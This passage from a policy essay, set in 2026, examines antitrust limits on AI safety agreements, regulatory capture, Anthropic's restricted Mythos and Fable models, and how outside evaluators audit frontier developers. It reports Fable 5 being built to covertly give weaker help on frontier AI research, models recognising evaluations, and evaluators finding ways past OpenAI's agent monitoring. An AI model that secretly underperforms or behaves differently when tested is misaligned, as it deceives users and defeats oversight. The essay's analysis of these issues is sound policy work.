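The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. Praising an essay does not amount to a promise to follow it, and Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support. The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement caused them a loss. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, two months after the alleged agreement, so they would need to show that the model would have arrived sooner or been better without it.

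Even if the lawsuit fails, such public proposals carry some risk, because the FTC has used its own statute against companies that invited competitors to collude, without having to prove that any of them accepted.

The damages might be modest. Suppose the companies had 10 million American subscribers who each paid $20 a month, and a slowdown cost them 5% of that value for six months. The subscribers would lose $60 million, and tripled damages would be $180 million, which is less than Anthropic earns in a day. But business customers spend far more and could bring their own claims, and a court could order the companies to end the agreement. No ruling in the case is known as of early December 2026.

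### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption two months before Amodei asked for one. A summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a way for developers to warn one another about Chinese distillation and other threats. Google supports the bill.

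The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies go beyond sharing warnings and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. The agreement would have to address a listed danger, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or AI that escapes human oversight.

If three developers wanted to hold back models with strong hacking abilities for 60 days, they would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which danger they had in mind and what they planned to restrict. They would not need its permission, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove that they had probably acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served any other purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the delay if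 it was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

The "insubstantial part" test would be hard to meet. A delay also lets each company sell its old model for longer, and a single email welcoming the extra revenue could undermine the defence. The secrecy is another weakness, because customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back their models.

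Under an earlier version, which the senators submitted on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the attorney general could have ended companies' immunity simply by determining that they were acting in bad faith (Congressional Record, 2026). An attorney general could have used that power against companies the administration disliked. The bill introduced ten days later left the decision to the courts.

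*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive. On 4 December, with the final package expected within days, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) named three chip-export bills that congressional leaders had agreed to include, but did not mention an antitrust exemption.

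### European law

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or looser "concerted practices". Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, explains that the European Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

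The Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly permissive about technical standards. A standard will normally be acceptable if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, access to the standard is available on fair terms and nobody has to comply. The last condition is a problem for safety, because a standard that developers can ignore gives little protection. A binding standard is not automatically illegal, but the developers would have to justify it.

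In the EU, Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the benefit can be one that consumers share with the rest of society, such as cleaner air. Developers could argue that preventing an AI-assisted pandemic is such a benefit, because their customers would be among the victims. European law may therefore leave slightly more room than American law for arguments about catastrophic risk, but an agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that substantial competition remain.

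In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers can avoid this kind of violation by agreeing on a minimum level of safety that everyone is free to exceed.

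### What developers can do now

Developers can lawfully share information about threats and incidents, run joint tests and publish common methods, as long as they don't share their commercial plans. Each can also set its own strict release threshold and invite an outside evaluator to report whether it complies. Developers do not break Section 1 by independently choosing the same threshold, but one that promises to keep its threshold only as long as the others keep theirs comes much closer to making an agreement.

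A binding threshold that developers set together is the hardest case to predict. The developers would have a reasonable defence if the threshold concerned a well-documented danger, applied equally to open-weight and closed models, and let a company release its model as soon as the model met it. Compute limits and joint slowdowns would be legally very risky without action by Congress or a formal agreement sponsored by the president.

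Competition law gives developers considerable freedom to write and run safety tests together, but much less freedom to enforce the results against one another or against companies outside the group. If a government requires every developer to pass a test before release, each can comply without agreeing to anything with its competitors.

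## Do safety rules protect the leading developers from competition?

A legal safety requirement avoids the antitrust problems of a private agreement, but it can also protect companies that already meet it from competitors that cannot afford to comply. The American state laws on frontier AI pose little of this risk because they spare small developers most of the cost. The limits that a leading developer sets on who may use its best models are a greater concern.

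### Regulation that an industry wants

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the word "capture" in his article.

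Stigler expected established companies with political influence to prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

He also tested the idea on trucks. By the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, every American state limited their weight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways that mostly carried goods long distances had less reason to lobby against them. States with longer rail journeys did allow heavier trucks. Each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with about a 2,900-pound higher limit for four-wheeled trucks, after allowing for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. These three factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled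 trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, rightly argues that Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978 even though most large airlines objected.

Stigler's theory predicts that leading AI developers will prefer a licensing system to a subsidy. It also predicts that they will try to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. The obvious substitute for a closed model is an open-weight one. But Stigler noticed that small companies often do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers therefore does not disprove his theory.

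### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss and can be profitable even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises. Salop and Scheffman warn that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

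Their model has one large company with market share σ and many small ones. If a rule adds ΔMC to the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, the large company can sell its existing output for more. The model implies a price increase of

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / (ε_s × (1 − σ)))

When the price rises by 1%, customers buy ε% less and the small companies produce ε_s% more. The large company gains if its average cost rises by less than ΔP. Suppose it has half the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. If a rule costs the small companies $1 per million tokens, the large company can charge 50 cents more, so it gains if its own compliance cost is less than 50 cents.

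However, much of the cost of an AI safety rule is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, test designers and auditors whether it sells a million tokens or a trillion. Fixed costs do not make the next token more expensive, so they help the leader mainly by driving a rival out or keeping one from starting. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, and works out when raising fixed costs is profitable.

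Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that leading developers will support rules that require what they already do. The newsletter AI Central makes this charge against the White House Accord, whose text says that its four layers of control might later become law. If the layers became law, the signatories would have written the rules and already built the internal teams, while smaller companies would still have to pay for their own.

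### Small companies and fixed costs

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. The table shows the burden with and without an exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 4% | None |
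| $50 million | 40% | None |

The exemption spares start-ups compliance costs that would ruin them but would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The heaviest burden then falls on a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million spends the entire $20 million increase on compliance. It might prefer to stay below the threshold for a while, or sell itself to a larger company.

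Some safety costs are variable. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 used about a fifth as much compute as the activity it covered. If a law required such monitoring, a small developer would pay in proportion to its size, and a large one would have no particular advantage unless it found a cheaper method.

Most published cost estimates are for other kinds of rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures are for high-risk applications such as software that screens job applicants. Testing whether a frontier model can break into a defended network costs far more, so the figures are a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs.

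### Where the laws draw the line

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law defines an affiliate by control (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so Google's revenue would put a start-up it controls over the threshold but would not count for one in which it holds a minority stake without control.

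New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds when its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compute it counts includes later training and fine-tuning of an existing foundation model, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. Depending on how regulators interpret this, a newcomer that builds on someone else's very large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer without paying for most of the training.

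The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and has no revenue threshold for these models. With chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for an assumed $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore face the EU's stricter duties even though neither American law covers it. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross each compute threshold unless governments raise it.

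California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They made these changes to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

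Leading developers that wanted to burden newcomers would have kept the audits and the $100 million revenue threshold, since a $20 million cost would take a fifth of the revenue of a company at that threshold. Instead, the threshold was raised, which helped smaller companies, and the audits were dropped and the fines lowered, which mostly helped large ones. If the industry did shape these laws, it weakened them for everyone rather than turning them into a barrier.

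### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence on how new compliance burdens affect online competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. The data came from repeated visits to each site throughout 2018, made through a connection that looked like a French user's. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, above all Google and Facebook, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

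By the end of the year, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels. The change lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of 2018. The longer-term figures are less certain because sites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. They also had data on which vendors sites used but not on what the vendors charged.

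The effects on mobile apps were larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Many of the missing apps would have been worthless, but the number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much. The paper estimates that in the long run GDPR reduces the value consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

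They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. These answers may understate the effect, since developers that had left the business could not reply. The study's main weakness is that the researchers could find few unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based.

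The app results are a poor guide to frontier AI. A student can write an app in a few weeks, so a modest legal bill may prevent its release, whereas a developer that can spend $140 million on training can also afford the legal costs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also have a revenue threshold, which the GDPR lacks.

The results for websites are more relevant, because website owners themselves chose to keep the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or lower legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might, for the same reasons, insist on a developer with a certified auditor. A legal exemption for small developers would then not help them much, because the hospital would still impose the requirement.

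### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Even without a law, a developer can also exclude other companies by refusing them its best model. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

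Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. At least five of the eleven partners now own shares in Anthropic.

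Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warned that the programme could break American antitrust law. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before competing browser makers could, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and nobody had explained how Anthropic chose who was. She also noted that OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019, yet the large-scale harms it feared never appeared. She proposed that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, so that officials could examine whether the security reasons were real and whether the restriction went further than necessary.

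Her legal argument depends on whether the partners agreed to keep others out or Anthropic alone chose its customers, but the competitive advantage she describes exists in either case.

Anthropic had much stronger security reasons for restricting access to Mythos than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anyone else with the same model could have found and exploited such flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, five months after Mythos appeared.

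The choice of who got access is harder to defend. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for structured access for academics and specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. An attacker with that expertise could use Mythos to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not know to look for, so excluding the specialists harms security as well as competition.

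The restriction did not last long for ordinary users. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as the restricted one, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Such a quick change may make people suspect that the danger had been exaggerated.

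Events later that week suggest that Anthropic released Fable 5 too soon. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and it had to switch off both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (*Fable's return and fallout*). The security rule took the leading developer's best products off the market for more than two weeks while its competitors' models stayed on sale.

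Anthropic still offers vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current Mythos and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. It costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic does not seem to be using scarcity to keep the price high.

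### The hidden limits on AI research

Another restriction on Fable 5 had much more to do with competition. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that Fable would, without telling users, give deliberately weaker help to those working on frontier AI development, such as systems for training large models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which lists methods such as altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. In cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly passed risky requests to a less capable model.

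Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. It argued that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and that the limits would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms. Critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

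The next day Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* explains that people who asked for help with training frontier models would now get answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, and would know it. This ended the secrecy but didn't address Howard's objection. If a leading developer's own models speed up its research, withholding that help from everyone else makes its lead harder to close. There may be a safety case for slowing AI research, but it applies to Anthropic's research too.

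### The charge of capture and the replies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in how governments treat start-ups.

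Cohere's Aidan Gomez complains more narrowly about who writes the rules. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

The state laws give Sacks's charge little support. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million escape most of the duties in both California and New York. The leading developers also did not campaign together for these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and AI Central reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to the state's safety bills only in September 2026. If SB 1047 had been an easy way to burden smaller rivals, OpenAI would have had less reason to fight it. But Anthropic could still gain from a rule that OpenAI disliked, so one leading developer's opposition does not disprove the charge against another.

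A rule that helps large companies can still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes two examples of such help from the economist Sam Peltzman. The banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. Large drug companies can pay for trials that prove a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small ones can, but few people would abolish drug trials for that reason.

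Suppose a safety rule costs AI customers $500 million a year by weakening competition, and could help prevent a $100 billion disaster. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point, whether or not the leading developers profit from it. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk with confidence, so a company that stands to profit can easily exaggerate the benefit, and its critics can easily dismiss it.

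### How to tell capture from sound regulation

A company's motives are hard to prove, and it may sincerely believe in a rule that makes it richer. It is more useful to examine the rule itself with questions like these:

- Does the duty follow the danger? A rule for any model that can design a pathogen treats a start-up and Google alike. One that requires every developer to be able to recall its model bans open weights, however harmless the model.
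- What must the leading developers change? If the answer is nothing, newcomers bear nearly all the cost. Such a rule can still stop the leaders from backsliding, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause training.
- Could a cheaper measure achieve the same safety? SB 53 sets up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, which could reduce costs for small developers.
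- Who decides on exceptions, and can a company that is turned down appeal to someone else?
- Does the restriction end when the reason for it does?

The table applies four of these questions to the cases above.

| Case | Follows the danger? | Cost to the leader | Who decides? | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Partly, since a company with low revenue can build a dangerous model | Small | Legislators and state officials | When legislators change it |
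| Limits on Mythos's hacking abilities | Yes | Lost sales and annoyed customers | Anthropic | Partly, after two months |
| Fable 5's limits on AI research | No, since Anthropic's own research was exempt | Very small | Anthropic | Only the secrecy ended |

The limits on AI research are the hardest to justify. Those on hacking are much easier to justify, but Anthropic still chooses who gets the full model, and some applicants compete with its shareholders. An outside body could publish the criteria for access and hear appeals from security firms and researchers whom Anthropic rejects. Anthropic could still cut off anyone who misused the model.

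## Who can independently check a handful of developers?

Outsiders can examine a frontier developer in depth only if the developer gives them access. In late 2026 a few small organisations have better access to Anthropic and OpenAI than outsiders had before, but the developers chose these organisations and negotiated the terms. Experience with pollution audits, company accounts and credit ratings suggests that a company should not choose or pay whoever checks it.

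### What a check requires

An external auditor needs access, a standard to check against and a reader who is entitled to the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought. White-box access includes the weights and everything that happens inside the model. An auditor may also need things outside the model, such as training data, logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. At the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access.

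An auditor can check a company against a law, the industry's best practice or the company's own promises, but an auditor who checks promises as vague as the Accord's learns little about whether a model is safe.

An audit report that only the company reads may help it fix faults, but nobody else can rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a version without commercial secrets.

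### Testing a model and auditing a company

Testers might have a model try to break into a simulated network, while auditors of the company ask whether customers received the version that was tested, who can switch off the monitoring, and what happened the last time an engineer objected to a release.

Aviation shows why the second kind of question matters. American regulators let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, which no test flight could have revealed.

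Model tests are also becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor who can read logs of a model's ordinary work inside the company has evidence that does not depend on the model failing to recognise a test.

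*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four assurance levels. The first matches the best practice of 2025. The second, which the paper recommends that the leading developers adopt soon, uses more internal information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

### Who does the work

Most evaluators are small non-profits. The best known, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). AVERI, which led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, focuses on how audits should work.

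The table shows the main arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at OpenAI.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
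| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Safeguards, and whether models behave as intended | Paid by Anthropic, and still at an early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
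| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. As of early December, there is no public information on whom Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX have hired. The deadline is the end of the month.

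### Employee-level access

Amodei promised in September that evaluators inside Anthropic would have access like an employee's, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. METR's team has company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

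Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". But a large team is not enough by itself. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, yet none were in the office whose trades later cost the bank more than $6 billion.

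OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

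Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators.

Small teams with good access have found faults. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to evade OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had similar success at Anthropic in March. But finding faults is easier than showing that none remain, and many evaluators get far less time. SecureBio had four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release, but a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs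 at least 20.

### An auditor with six clients

The international ethics code for accountants treats getting more than 15% of revenue from a single large client as a threat to independence. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six signatories would exceed that limit with every client if they paid equal fees, because each would provide about 17% of its revenue.

Having few clients also gives an auditor less to lose by hiding a fault. Suppose an auditor has n clients that each pay a fee of v. If it reports a serious fault, the client drops it with probability q, so honesty costs qv on average. If it hides the fault, outsiders discover this with probability r, and all n clients leave because the auditor's word has become worthless. Hiding the fault therefore costs rnv, and honesty is the cheaper choice if

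r > q/n

If q is 50%, an auditor with 50 clients should be honest when the chance of exposure is above 1%, but for an auditor with six clients the chance must be above 8.3%. The economist Linda DeAngelo used similar reasoning in 1981 to argue that large accountancy firms do better audits than small ones.

A large accountancy firm could easily absorb the loss of one safety contract, but a dispute over safety could also put its other work for the developer at risk. EY, which has annual revenue of more than $50 billion, audits the accounts of Google's parent company and of Meta. Accenture has a similar conflict, because it helps Anthropic sell AI to businesses while Faculty evaluates Anthropic's models.

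Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that quits in protest loses access to the models it studies, and the developer can invite another evaluator.

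Most people who know how frontier models work have worked for a developer or know people who work for one. METR shares a research centre with some developers' employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation after the investigation ended.

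*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Such ties affect whom the public and politicians will believe, but excluding everyone who has them would leave few competent auditors.

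A large advantage of concentration is that auditors can examine a handful of companies thoroughly at modest cost. A team of 50 auditors at each of six developers would cost $300 million a year, assuming $500,000 per auditor and $25 million per developer for computing and secure offices. That is about a day and a half of Anthropic's computing commitments. Auditing all 47 developers in the OECD's count the same way would cost $2.35 billion a year and require 2,350 auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on such assessments, so six developers are about as many as the field could examine in this depth.

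### Accountants and rating agencies

Spreading revenue over many clients does little good if the person who signs the audit report depends on one of them. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and revenue of about $9 billion when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron had been paying Andersen about $25 million a year for auditing and $27 million for consulting, together about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been a very honest auditor, but Enron's fees mattered enormously to the partners in Houston who managed the account.

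Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years. An independent committee of the board hires the auditor, although the company still pays. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), funded by a levy on listed companies and, later, brokers, to inspect the auditors. PCAOB inspectors still find audits that follow the procedures without looking hard at the evidence.

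Credit-rating agencies are a closer parallel, because a few large banks packaged much of the mortgage debt that the agencies rated before the 2008 crisis. The banks paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they disliked a preliminary opinion. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

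Credit rating agencies seem to have treated their biggest customers most generously. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012). Among securities sold between 2004 and 2006, those from large issuers later fell further in price. Investors apparently suspected this generosity, since they had demanded higher yields from large issuers from the start. Users of an AI audit would find it harder to protect themselves, because no market price shows how much they should discount a favourable report.

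### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to improve such a market comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting factories there must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year randomised trial of a different system. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, about half of which continued as before. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

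Under the old system the reports were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they were more honest about the factories assigned to them than about those that had hired them, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

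The factories also became cleaner. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial doesn't isolate the effects of random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Auditing frontier AI also differs from auditing factories in other ways. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, and a second team could rerun a model test or reread a sample of the same logs, but no instrument measures whether a company's managers listen to its safety staff. Factory owners also knew that the regulator could close them down, which gave them a reason to care what an honest auditor wrote.

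### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

In 2010, the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which credit-rating agency gave a complex security its first rating, so that banks could not shop around for a favorable one. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the board was never created.

Assigning auditors to six AI developers would be simple, but there are few auditors to choose from. If five organisations were qualified and one was drawn at random each year, a developer would get the same auditor every five years on average. Excluding auditors with conflicts of interest would make repeats more frequent. An assigned auditor would also need a legal right of entry. METR can work at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed, and a lottery that sent it to Meta would achieve nothing if Meta refused to let it in.

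Pooled fees are easier to introduce. CNBC reports that Anthropic says money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and OpenAI could fund the entire $300 million programme with less than 0.25% of their combined annualised revenue. The fund's managers would also have to choose the auditors, because auditors would still compete to please developers if each developer picked its own.

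### Licences and the Illinois law

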